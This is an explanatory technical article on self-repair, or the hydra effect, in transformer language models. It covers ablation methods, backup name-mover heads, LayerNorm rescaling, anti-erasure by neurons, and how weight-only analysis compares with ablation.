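# Self-repair and the hydra effect in transformers: what weight-only analysis avoids and what it misses

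## Attention heads, their weight matrices and what ablation measures

Self-repair occurs in transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models. When a researcher disables one part of a transformer while it processes a text, later parts often change their output and offset some of the loss. This is also called the hydra effect, after *The Hydra Effect* (2023), in which McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues saw one attention layer grow in influence after they knocked out another.

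Self-repair complicates mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's answers by its internal computations. One of the field's standard methods is ablation, which means disabling parts of a model and measuring the damage. If later parts compensate, the measured damage understates how important the disabled part was. Some researchers avoid ablation and instead read the trained weights, the fixed numbers that training leaves behind, without running the model. Comparing the two approaches requires some knowledge of how a transformer is built and what ablation measures.

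### The residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well it would fit as the next token. Between input and output, the model keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each token position. In GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, the vector has 768 entries.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat this running vector as a communication channel and call it the residual stream. It starts out as the embedding of the token, a vector that the model looks up in a table. Each layer then computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. Since layers only ever add, the final vector $r$ at a position is a plain sum:

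$$r = e + \sum_i C_i$$

Here $e$ is the embedding and $C_i$ is the output of component $i$. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) count anything that adds its own output to the stream as a component. This can be a whole attention layer, a single attention head, an MLP layer (a multilayer perceptron, which processes each position separately) or a single MLP neuron. The sum holds at any of these levels of detail.

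The residual stream is a running sum, which matters for self-repair in two ways. First, a component in layer 3 can feed a component in layer 9 directly, because its contribution is still in the sum when layer 9 reads it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the resulting graph, in which any component may influence any later one. Removing an early component therefore alters the input to everything downstream. Second, information stays in the stream until a later component writes its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this, and suspected a kind of memory management.

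### What a head does

An attention head moves information from one token position to another. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads in each. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and each adds its own output to the residual stream.

Take the head's work at position $i$. It compares the stream vector there, $x_i$, with the vector $x_j$ at every position up to and including $i$, and each comparison gives a score:

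$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j$$

$W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's query and key weights. A softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that sum to one, converts the scores (after a fixed scaling) into attention weights $A_{ij}$. The head then passes the source vectors through its value weights $W_V$ and output weights $W_O$, and adds up the results in proportion to the attention:

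$$h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The four weight matrices therefore act only in two pairs, the QK matrix $W_Q^\top W_K$ and the OV matrix $W_O W_V$. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) repeats the interpretation that the QK matrix captures where information comes from and the OV matrix captures what information moves.

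Because the QK and OV matrices act separately, a head can make mistakes. Elhage and colleagues studied small models with a single attention layer and found heads that raised the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Any such head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because its QK matrix links "in" and "at" back to "keep", its OV matrix links "keep" forward to "mind" and "bay", and neither matrix links all three words. They found this by multiplying out the weights, which illustrates what weight-only analysis can do.

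There is also a technical reason to study the products rather than the four matrices separately. Bento (2026) points out in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* that one can transform the key weights by any invertible matrix and undo the change in the query weights, and the QK matrix stays exactly the same. The individual entries of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are therefore partly arbitrary. Many newer models use rotary position encoding, which inserts a rotation between the two matrices that depends on how far apart the tokens are. A head in these models has one QK matrix for each distance, and fewer transformations leave all of them unchanged.

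### Breaking a matrix into directions

An OV matrix in GPT-2 small has 768 rows and 768 columns, so nearly 590,000 entries, and staring at them is no use. But the head squeezes everything it moves through a space of only 64 dimensions, so the matrix can do far less than its size suggests. The singular value decomposition, or SVD, makes this visible. It rewrites any matrix $M$ as a sum of very simple ones:

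$$M = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

Each term, or channel, takes the incoming vector's component along an input direction $v_k$, multiplies it by a gain $\sigma_k$ (the singular value), and outputs that much of an output direction $u_k$. The input directions are all at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. If a matrix has two channels with gains of 5 and 0.1, a vector of length 1 along the first input direction comes out with length 5, and a vector of length 1 along the second comes out with length 0.1.

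A head in GPT-2 small has at most 64 channels with nonzero gain, and a measure called effective rank estimates how many of them account for an appreciable share of that gain. The terms of the QK matrix have a slightly different meaning. Each one pairs a direction at the attending position with a direction at the position it attends to, and the score is high when the vector at each position has a large component along its direction.

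In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) decompose attention heads and MLP layers in this way and argue that a single head can hold several overlapping subfunctions, each along its own directions. If so, a head may be too coarse a unit to ablate or score. The individual directions can be unstable, though. When two singular values are nearly equal, a tiny change in the weights can rotate their directions into each other, and only the plane they span has a stable meaning.

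### Removing a component

Ablating a component means running the model on an input, replacing that component's output with another value, and letting the rest of the computation continue. Li and Janson (2024) describe the usual replacements in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of inputs, and resample ablation uses the component's output on another, randomly drawn input. All three remove what the component computed about the current input.

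Li and Janson distinguish two effects of ablation. Deletion is the loss of information that later components needed, and spoofing occurs when the replacement value brings in false information. A resampled output may lead the model to treat the prompt as if it were a different prompt, while a zero may produce a combination of activations that never arose in training.

To see how much of the damage comes from spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement that hurts the model least and compared it with the standard methods on indirect object identification. In this task, the model reads that Mary and John went to a store and Mary gave something to somebody, and it should answer "John". For the median head or MLP layer, the best constant caused 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. The best constant contains no more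 information about the prompt than the other replacements do, so the extra damage from the standard methods must come from spoofing.

Spoofing makes a component look more important than it is, self-repair makes it look less important, and a single ablation score combines both effects. How much this matters depends on how the score is used. Li and Subramani zero-ablated whole groups of components across five models and six tasks, and reached the same conclusions when they repeated the work with mean ablation. Coarse comparisons may well hold even when the choice of ablation method changes individual scores several-fold. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) treats all the standard ablations as uncalibrated doses of the same intervention.

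### Direct effect, total effect and the size of a repair

Self-repair is a gap between two measures of importance, both of which use the logit of the right answer.

At the end of the network, the model rescales the final stream vector (normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. If the rescaling factor is fixed at its value in the intact run, the correct token's logit is a sum of one term per component, plus a constant. The term for component $i$ is its direct effect, $w \cdot C_i$, where $C_i$ is the component's output and $w$ is the correct token's row with the rescaling folded in. The direct effect measures how much the component's own output raises or lowers the correct token's logit while every other component stays the same.

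An ablation measures a component's total effect. The experimenter changes the component, lets everything after it recompute, and takes the difference in the logit. McGrath and colleagues define the total and direct effects as two interventions on the same causal graph. For the direct effect, the experimenter also resets all other variables to their original values.

The two can differ widely for quite ordinary reasons. A head that works at an early token position has no direct effect on the prediction at the last position, since only another attention head can carry its output across, yet the whole answer may depend on it. One would therefore expect the total effect to be the larger of the two, if anything: ablation takes away the direct contribution and may break later components that relied on it. Self-repair is the case where the total effect comes out smaller. Rushing and Nanda measure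 it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the ablated head's own direct effect.

In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token. They resample-ablate it, and because the replacement comes from unrelated text, the head's direct effect on this token drops to nearly zero, a change of about −0.5. If later parts of the model didn't react, the logit would also fall by 0.5, but it falls by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so later parts of the model compensated for three fifths of the loss.

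If ablating the same head had lowered the logit by 0.8, the formula would give −0.3. Rushing and Nanda would call this downstream breakage, meaning that later components do worse without the head. If the logit had risen, the self-repair would exceed 0.5 and the model would be doing better on that token than before the ablation. For a head that pushes against the correct answer, the signs flip, and self-repair is expected to be negative.

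The formula gives the net change in everything other than the head, whether that comes from later heads, later MLP layers or the final rescaling, but it doesn't identify the mechanism. It also doesn't show which measure to trust. Rushing and Nanda ask whether a head with a high direct effect and perfect repair is irrelevant, or important and compensated for, and they leave the question open. They also warn that ablation can put a model into internal states that no input could produce, so some apparent repair may only be an unusual response to those states.

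### Reading the weights instead

Static weight analysis measures properties of a model from its trained parameters alone, without running any input through it, much as static analysis in software engineering checks a program's source code without executing it. For instance, Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, estimate from the weights how strongly each head in a model implements a given operation. Ablating a head changes activations but not weights, so such a score is the same whether or not later components would have compensated.

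What it leaves out shows up once the decomposition of the OV matrix goes into the formula for a head's output:

$$h_i = \sum_j \sum_k A_{ij}\, \sigma_k\, (v_k \cdot x_j)\, u_k$$

The gains $\sigma_k$ and the directions $u_k$ and $v_k$ are fixed when training ends, but the attention weights $A_{ij}$ and the amounts $v_k \cdot x_j$ depend on the text. A score built from the gains counts a channel with a very large gain in full, even if the channel adds nothing to the stream because the head never attends to a vector that points along its input direction. Bento writes that his weight-only score for a head's sensitivity to position measures "capacity, not usage", so a head with a high score may still ignore position on a given input. Compensation cannot distort a weight-only score, but it is an open question how much of what we want to know about a head depends on the input.

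## Ablation experiments: what later layers do when a part is removed

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) came across compensation while trying to explain, in *Interpretability in the Wild*, how GPT-2 small does indirect object identification, the task with Mary and John at the store. They measured the margin, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

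"Interpretability in the Wild" traced the behaviour to 26 heads. In the last step, three of them, the name movers, attend from the final position to the right name and copy it to the output. Two others, the negative name movers, attend to the same name and lower its logit.

To check that they had missed no other copies, Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once. They used mean ablation, averaging over prompts with three unrelated names, so the replacement preserved the sentence's grammar but not the recipient's identity. The margin fell by only 5%, although it should have collapsed if these three heads wrote the answer.

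Wang and colleagues then measured every head's direct effect again in the damaged model. Heads that had contributed a little before the removal were now the main contributors. The negative name movers counted less against the answer, and one now counted in its favour. The researchers called eight of the newly active heads backup name movers. A backup head, in this sense, contributes little in the intact model and more once another head is removed.

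Wang and colleagues admit that the cut-off they used to identify the eight backup heads, an effect above 2%, was arbitrary. Only four of the eight behave much like name movers. Of the other four, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one mostly copies the wrong name, and one attends to the wrong name and writes against it. Rushing and Nanda note that on more general text, the backup heads sometimes move names even in the undamaged model.

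Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so it learns not to depend on any one of them. They did not know whether the effect would occur outside their special case.

### Whole layers and factual recall

McGrath and colleagues answered both questions with a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model that had the same design as DeepMind's Chinchilla and was trained without dropout. They used 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a dataset of factual statements, each cut off just before the answer, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. For every prompt, they ablated each attention and MLP layer in turn at the final position by substituting the layer's output on 15 other prompts, then measured the change in the logit of the model's own top answer.

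The researchers expected the total effect of an ablation to be at least as large as the direct effect, since removing a layer can also disrupt later layers. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller, and outside the late layers the two measures hardly correlated. This disagreement was a problem for interpretability because both measures are natural definitions of importance. It was also odd that training would produce protection against losing a layer, since this never happens in ordinary use and the parameters involved seem wasted.

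To find out what offset part of the damage from each ablation, McGrath and colleagues computed every layer's direct effect before and after it. When they removed attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 had a much larger direct effect, while the other attention layers barely changed. Several later MLP layers that had been lowering the top answer's score now lowered it less.

For each ablation, they summed the downstream changes, and for each layer they regressed this sum on the direct effect of the removed layer. At layer 23 the fit explained 92% of the variance. The slope was below one at every layer past the thirteenth, so the repair was incomplete, but at the middle layers it restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, ablating an attention layer that adds 1.0 to the answer's logit would lower the logit by only about 0.3.

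The 92% measures how well the size of the loss predicts the size of the response, while the 70% measures how much of the loss is restored. A response could be perfectly predictable and still tiny. At layer 23, almost the whole response came from MLP layers acting less strongly, so the 92% has little to do with one attention layer compensating for another. Attention layers played a larger part when the ablation was earlier in the network. The relation broke down for the first and last layers, since the first have almost no direct effect to make up for and the last have few layers after them.

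Self-repair does not require dropout. McGrath and colleagues suggest instead, as a conjecture, that training may occasionally break a component and so reward robustness. The effect does not require a large model either, since *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) reports that it emerges in toy models. The paper scores how much each later layer gains in influence after an earlier one is set to zero.

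### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole attention layer is crude, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text, so Rushing and Nanda ablated heads one at a time on the kind of text the models had learned from. In their main experiment, they resample-ablated each head in Pythia-1B over a million tokens of the Pile, the model's training dataset. They repeated the work on other Pythia sizes, GPT-2 models and Llama-7B.

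In all of these models, ablating many of the later heads did less damage than their direct effects would predict. This held even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where no later attention or MLP layer can compensate, so the final rescaling (LayerNorm) must account for some of the self-repair. To compare models, Rushing and Nanda averaged over only the 2% of tokens on which a head had its highest direct effect, because most heads matter on few tokens.

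The averages also hide large differences between tokens. Rushing and Nanda plotted individual heads of Pythia-410M across 5,000 tokens. For two heads with clear repair on average, the repair on a single token could be close to zero or could exceed the head's whole direct effect, in which case the model predicted the token better without the head. A third head, number 14 in layer 20, had large direct effects on some tokens, but these showed no clear relation to how much worse the model predicted those tokens when the head was removed. Rushing and Nanda had suspected that the correlations in earlier work were weak because removing entire layers is crude, but the results for single heads were no cleaner.

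Because the amount of repair varies, ablation scores can't be corrected with a fixed rule, such as dividing each by 0.3 on the assumption that later layers always restore 70% of the effect. Rushing and Nanda say that such a rule fails on their data. Repair is hard even to summarize in one figure, because repair as a fraction of direct effect becomes extremely large when the direct effect is near zero. Rushing and Nanda doubt that self-repair has a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues dispute this, arguing that much apparent repair occurs because later layers already opposed the removed part in the intact model and stop doing so once it is gone.

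### Removing heads together

If other heads mask the loss of a name mover, removing those heads too should expose the loss. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the eleven heads that Wang and colleagues had identified. It used zero ablation and a single sentence template, on which GPT-2 small has a margin of 2.57 before any heads are removed.

| Heads removed | Sum of the losses from removing each alone | Loss from removing them together |
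|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The model still works when either group of heads is removed alone, but removing both reduces the margin by nearly twice the sum of the separate reductions. For random sets of the same size, the effects were roughly additive. Scoring these heads one at a time would attribute about a quarter of the margin to them, although together they account for half.

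Gong and colleagues also measured direct effects before and after removing the three name movers. In the intact model, the name movers contribute 2.52 to the margin, the eight backups 0.57 and the other 133 heads −0.77. With the name movers removed, the backups contribute 1.68 and the other heads 0.39. The backups therefore gain 1.11 and the other heads 1.17. Some of the other heads' gain presumably comes from the negative name movers, whose negative contribution Wang and colleagues had already seen shrink. Part of both gains may be rescaling, since each run uses its own normalisation. Even so, the eight backups account for only about half of the repair, which helps explain why half the margin survives when all eleven heads are removed.

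A mismatch between joint and summed losses does not prove that anything compensated. In the model described in *Accordion* (2026), which runs some of its layers a second time, the mismatch goes the other way. Removing the second pass of layers 7, 8 and 9 one at a time raised the loss by a total of 24.65 thousandths of a nat per token, while removing all three together raised it by 8.07. This could happen if the layers build on one another, so that removing one already disrupts what the others add. *Accordion* cautions that the discrepancy does not identify a mechanism of compensation.

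Better evidence comes from preventing the backups from responding. After removing the name movers, Gong and colleagues held the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model, and the margin fell by a further 0.57. This is about half of the 1.11 that the backups had gained in direct effect, possibly because other components then made up some of the difference. The backups also responded gradually, with their output growing at every step as Gong and colleagues turned the name movers down a quarter at a time.

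### Searching for backups

Wang and colleagues found the backups because they knew which direction in the output to watch. Conditional co-ablation, the method that gives Gong and colleagues' paper its title, looks for backups without knowing the right answer. It starts from a set of heads $S$ that the analyst already believes to be important, and measures the effect of ablating each other head $u$ twice, once in the intact model and once with $S$ removed. The score is the growth between the two:

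$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}\big(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_\emptyset - z_{\{u\}}\big)$$

Here $z_M$ is the vector of logits after ablating the set $M$, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in logits as its variance across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's next-token probabilities and averaged over prompts. A change that shifts all logits equally has zero variance, which is appropriate because it doesn't affect the predictions. A head scores high if removing it has a large effect only after $S$ is ablated, and scores zero if removing it has the same effect whether or not $S$ is ablated, however large that effect is.

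With this method, ranking 141 candidate heads for the name movers took 283 runs over the prompts. Gong and colleagues measure ranking quality by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head (0.5 is guessing). Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941, compared with 0.603 for single ablation in the intact model and 0.665 for the best attribution score from the intact model, a gradient-based estimate called AtP* GradDrop. Measuring only the damaged model gave 0.758, so most of the advantage comes from comparing the two conditions. Gong and colleagues also prove that scores from the intact model can fail to distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant head.

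The ranking depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much damage removing them does. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 sets that best matched the name movers in damage and depth. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave an average AUC of about 0.40.

The AUC of 0.941 should still be read with care because it covers the whole ranking, and most of the 141 heads are easy to rule out. The top eight places contain four of the eight backups, and the top twenty contain six. The labels are also open to question because they depend on an arbitrary threshold. Gong and colleagues partly addressed this problem by building a second reference set of five dormant heads, which they identified from the intact model alone using attention patterns, copying behaviour and small direct effects. On that set, their method scored 0.983 and single ablation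 scored 0.444.

Backup heads can also be identified in the intact model. With nothing ablated, ranking heads by how closely the size of their output rises and falls with that of the name movers gives an AUC of 0.93. Ranking them by how much attention they pay to the right name gives 0.96, though this requires knowing what a name mover does. Ranking heads by how much they currently contribute, using the same runs, fails to find the backups.

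Outside GPT-2 small, there are no labelled backups to recover, and the evidence for the method is thinner. In eight models of up to 8 billion parameters, Gong and colleagues removed four induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it, plus ten more heads selected by their score. In every model, removing these fourteen heads caused a larger total loss than removing the same four induction heads plus ten random heads. Averaged across model families, the loss was 6.70 times as large, but selecting the ten heads with AtP* GradDrop, which needs no prior ablation, gave a ratio of 6.86.

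### Small models, larger models and compression

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, found a similar pattern of hidden redundancy in transformers with four layers of four heads, trained from scratch to reverse or sort lists of numbers. Some components had large gradients, which usually suggests importance, but removing them one at a time did little harm. On sorting, removing one lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing the whole group lowered it by 43.8.

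Ye describes this as 14 times the damage that the individual results predict. However, that ratio compares the group with one average member. Comparing the group with the sum over its members would be fairer and would give a smaller number. The joint loss also varied widely between runs, from 10 to 73 points, and in one run it was 14 points while single removals already caused an average loss of 9. Ye also counted a list as correct only if every number was in place. Such a score can stay the same through several small errors and then drop sharply, even if no component compensates for another. Ye leaves open whether pretrained language models show the same structure.

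In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence for larger models. They used the same two-name task with six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. In each model, they zeroed increasing numbers of the heads that retrieve the right name. Ten heads may contribute far more in one model than in another, so they compared the models at the point where the removed heads had contributed 0.5 logits to the margin.

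The smallest model repaired about 0.55 logits, so its margin ended slightly above where it began. The largest repaired roughly a quarter of its loss, leaving about 0.38 logits. Part of the repair came from heads that normally suppress the predicted name and now suppressed it less. Gupta and colleagues then measured how much the remaining heads made up for the rest of the loss. At a somewhat larger deficit of about 0.8 logits, these heads offset about 80% of the remainder in the smallest model, but only about 10% in models with 2.8 billion parameters or more. The overall decline in repair with size also appeared in a second model family, OPT.

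This is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of McGrath and colleagues, whose 7-billion-parameter model restored about 70% at its middle layers. But they removed whole layers during factual recall, while the other experiment removed selected heads as the model copied a name from its context. The measures also differed. A response that raises both names' logits equally counts as repair when the measure is one token's logit, and cancels out when the measure is the difference between the two. The decline with size is well supported only for the name-copying task, and the largest model in any of these experiments has 12 billion parameters.

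Gupta and colleagues also damaged heads without removing them. In Pythia-410M, they rounded the attention weights of ten retrieval heads to 4 bits, with deliberately poor calibration. The heads lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, but the margin fell by only 0.54. This compensation bears on the suspicion that repair is merely a model's odd reaction to internal states that no input could produce, because rounding is a milder disturbance than replacing a head's output with zeros. A badly rounded head still reads its input and writes a degraded version of its usual output.

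### What ablation still finds

Rushing and Nanda argue that ablation is still useful despite self-repair, because circuit analysis needs only a yes or no for each component, and importance is heavily concentrated in a few of them. Suppose one head adds 2.0 to the answer's logit and most others add less than 0.1. If later layers restore 70% of the loss, ablating the first head still lowers the logit by 0.6, and the head still ranks first. Self-repair would cause problems only for borderline components, where uneven repair could change whether they are included in the circuit.

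This argument holds up well where repair is moderate, but it is weak for the task on which self-repair was first studied. The three name movers directly contribute 2.52 to the margin, yet removing them lowers it by only 0.28. Gong and colleagues easily found random sets of three heads whose removal lowered it about as much, by 0.295 in one comparison. Ablation scores alone would therefore not have singled out the heads that write most of the answer on this task. Rushing and Nanda concede that repair may be complete, or more than complete, on narrow sets of prompts, which are what circuit analysis mostly uses.

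Later layers seem to compensate for the removal of only some kinds of heads. Rushing and Nanda report anecdotally that they saw no repair of induction heads or of previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one. They speculate that such basic jobs come up in every text and so have dedicated heads. Some of Gong and colleagues' results are consistent with this. In the two-name task, removing the induction heads reduced the margin by 1.34, and removing the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the wrong name, reduced it by 1.31. Each reduction is more than four times the one from removing the name movers.

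These heads, however, affect the answer mostly through other heads, and the induction heads act at an earlier position, from which they have no direct effect on the answer. A measure that defines repair as the gap between direct and total effect cannot detect repair of such heads, as Rushing and Nanda acknowledge of their own results. Gong and colleagues used a different test on repeated sequences of random tokens. They removed the induction heads, then froze each remaining head at its output from the intact model to measure how much it had contributed to the repair. Heads with more conditional growth tended to contribute more, with an average rank correlation of 0.19, against 0.20 in the corresponding test for name movers. Both correlations are weak, but they suggest that induction heads may have some backup.

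## Experiments on the mechanism: recruited backups or standing opposition

The mechanism behind self-repair matters for weight-only analysis, and it can't be inferred from the amount of repair after an ablation. If a later neuron always opposes what a certain head writes, the connection between them exists in the weights before any ablation. If the repair comes from the final normalisation, the weights contain no specific connection responsible for it.

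### Rescaling by the final normalisation

Rushing and Nanda expected attention heads and MLP layers to do nearly all of the repair. Part of it turned out to come from LayerNorm, the rescaling step before the unembedding, which interpretability work often treats as a technicality. LayerNorm divides the final residual stream by a factor $S$ that is proportional to the length of the stream vector. Ablating a head changes the vector, and so changes the factor to some new value $S'$. If no other component reacts, the correct token's logit changes by

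$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Here $\text{logit}$ is the correct token's logit in the intact model, relative to the average over the vocabulary, and $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. The second term is the loss one would expect. The first term appears because the model now divides everything that remains by $S'$ instead of $S$, so the remaining logit grows when $S'$ is smaller than $S$.

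A small rescaling can matter because the whole logit is usually much larger than one head's share of it. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 12, the head contributes 0.5 to it, and removing the head gives $S/S' = 1.02$. The first term adds 0.24 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.27 instead of 0.5, which means the rescaling repairs nearly half of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that removing a component shortens the stream because components often write in similar directions, especially when several of them predict the same token. A replacement output from unrelated text points in a different direction, so it doesn't restore the length. They checked this on a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. The scaling factor shrank on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under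 zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head in the same layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been supporting that token. No attention or MLP layer comes after these heads, so only LayerNorm can be responsible.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect across many layers and models. For each token, they added up the changes in direct effect of all later heads and MLP layers, attributed the rest of the self-repair to LayerNorm, and divided that remainder by the head's direct effect. They capped each fraction between 0% and 100% to keep out extreme values, which makes the average hard to interpret. They note that a 30% average could instead mean that rescaling exceeds the head's whole direct effect on 30% of tokens. Elsewhere in the paper they describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which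 is a different quantity, and they advise treating the number as a sign that the mechanism exists.

Two experiments from 2026 give rescaling a smaller role.

| Experiment | Intervention | What the percentage is a share of | Part due to rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | Resample ablation of single heads on ordinary text | The head's direct effect | About 30% |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Giving one or two neurons their value from an opposite statement, in a true-or-false task | The change in a later neuron's contribution | At most 4.5% |
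| Gong and colleagues | Zero ablation of the three name movers in the two-name task | The growth in the squared effect of removing a backup head | About 19% |

The percentages are not comparable. Ahmad and colleagues replaced one signal with an opposite one instead of deleting it, which need not shorten the residual stream. In two of their models, the stream grew longer on true statements as they strengthened the intervention. They say their bound does not apply to deletion. They also measured a margin between two answers, which rescaling changes less. A 2% increase adds 0.24 to a logit of 12 but only 0.05 to GPT-2 small's margin of 2.57 in the two-name task.

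Gong and colleagues deleted heads and tested the role of normalisation by holding the scaling factor of every LayerNorm in the model, not just the last, at its value from the intact run. The backups kept 81% of their growth. The average growth of the other heads fell from about zero to below zero, so rescaling had been raising the scores of heads that were not backups. The method separated backups from other heads better with the factors frozen.

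The size and sign of the changes give a simpler reason to doubt that rescaling explains the backup heads. Removing the name movers nearly tripled the backups' direct contribution and turned that of the remaining heads from negative to positive. Rescaling multiplies every contribution by the same positive factor, so it cannot reverse a sign, and it cannot triple some contributions while the stream stays nearly the same length. Rescaling is a real source of repair after deletion, but something else must have changed in these heads. The weights also hold no trace of rescaling itself, because how much the stream shortens depends on how the outputs line up on a particular input.

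### Neurons that stop opposing

Later components can also repair a loss by suppressing the model's top answer less. McGrath and colleagues had seen this in late MLP layers, which lower that answer's score but lower it less after an ablation. They called the lowering erasure. Rushing and Nanda call its disappearance anti-erasure and give a small example.

An early component adds $x$ to a token's logit. A later component reads that output and adds $-0.7x$, so together they add $0.3x$. The early component's direct effect is still $x$, because it is measured with the later component's output held fixed. Zero-ablating the early component also removes the later component's $-0.7x$, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. The usual formula gives a self-repair of $-0.3x - (-x) = 0.7x$, although no component has replaced the early component's contribution.

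The example depends on a causal link between the two components. If a third component upstream drives both, ablating the first leaves the $-0.7x$ in place and the logit falls by the full $x$. Identifying erasure therefore requires changing the first component and checking whether the second changes in response, not just finding components with opposite contributions.

Rushing and Nanda examined single neurons by resample-ablating a head in Pythia-160M. They selected the tokens on which the last MLP layer repaired the most, and found the neuron that repaired most on each one. In most cases, that neuron had been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less after the ablation. The MLP layer as a whole often raised that logit strongly, so an analysis of entire layers would have missed the opposing effect of these neurons.

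A few neurons can account for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, the final MLP layer has 11,008 neurons, and the strongest repairer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens where that head mattered most. But the largest of 11,008 changes will look large under almost any mechanism. Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 40% of the neurons change slightly after an ablation, in both directions, and largely cancel one another. If so, the top few can add up to more than the whole layer's net repair. In Llama-7B, only the top neuron had typically opposed the correct token before the ablation.

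The neurons involved also vary with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Attention heads can erase as well, through copy suppression, in which a head lowers the score of a token that earlier layers already predict.

Unlike rescaling, anti-erasure requires particular connections. The later neuron must have input weights that pick up what the head writes, directly or through other components, and output weights that write in the opposite direction. Training fixes both sets of weights, so they could show which neurons are able to erase a given head's output. But because the neurons involved vary so much, the weights would not show which of them matter on a given text.

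### Iterative inference

Anti-erasure does not explain why a head that was contributing little would start writing the answer. Rushing and Nanda propose a more speculative explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. It holds that the residual stream carries a draft of the final prediction, and that many layers each reduce the remaining error in it rather than performing a specific step in a long circuit.

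In the two-name task, an early component would write a signal that a name needs to be moved. Several later heads could move it. The first one to read the signal does so, and probably also writes a signal that the name has been moved. If an experimenter removes that head, the first signal stays in the stream without the second, so a later head moves the name. This would explain why a model has parameters that seem to protect against damage that never occurs in normal use. The later heads would be there for ordinary work, and the repair would be a side effect.

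Some evidence fits the idea that the name movers' output normally suppresses the backup heads. Rushing and Nanda took the residual stream at the point where the name movers read it and fed it to the backup heads, which then began moving names. The two kinds of head evidently respond to something in common. But as Rushing and Nanda point out, this intervention is equivalent to zeroing every component in between, so it cannot show that the name movers' own output causes the suppression.

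Another test added a head's output to the stream that the same head reads. One head in GPT-2 medium then contributed less to the correct token, and the reduction grew as the added output increased from one to three to five times its normal size. A head that marks its own task as finished would behave this way. But other heads contributed more when given their own output, and some did both. Such heads have no obvious role under the hypothesis.

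Rushing and Nanda also list evidence against their own account. They saw no repair of induction heads or previous-token heads, and many circuits need their parts to act in a fixed order. For example, the S-inhibition heads have to steer the name movers before the name movers act, which is hard to describe as repeated refinement of an answer. Rushing and Nanda conclude that many heads may not work iteratively. That seems right. Iterative inference may still explain late heads that can replace one another, but it explains little about the earlier parts of a circuit.

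### Putting ablations on a scale

McGrath and colleagues illustrate the central ambiguity with a toy model. The output $y$ is the sum of an upstream value $x$ and a downstream response $f$, and in the intact model $x$ equals the input $u$. Under erasure, $f = -x$, so $y = 0$. Under what they call self-repair, $f = 0$ when $x = u$, and $f = u$ otherwise. Setting $x$ to zero leaves $y$ unchanged in both cases, but the downstream part stops responding under erasure and starts responding under self-repair.

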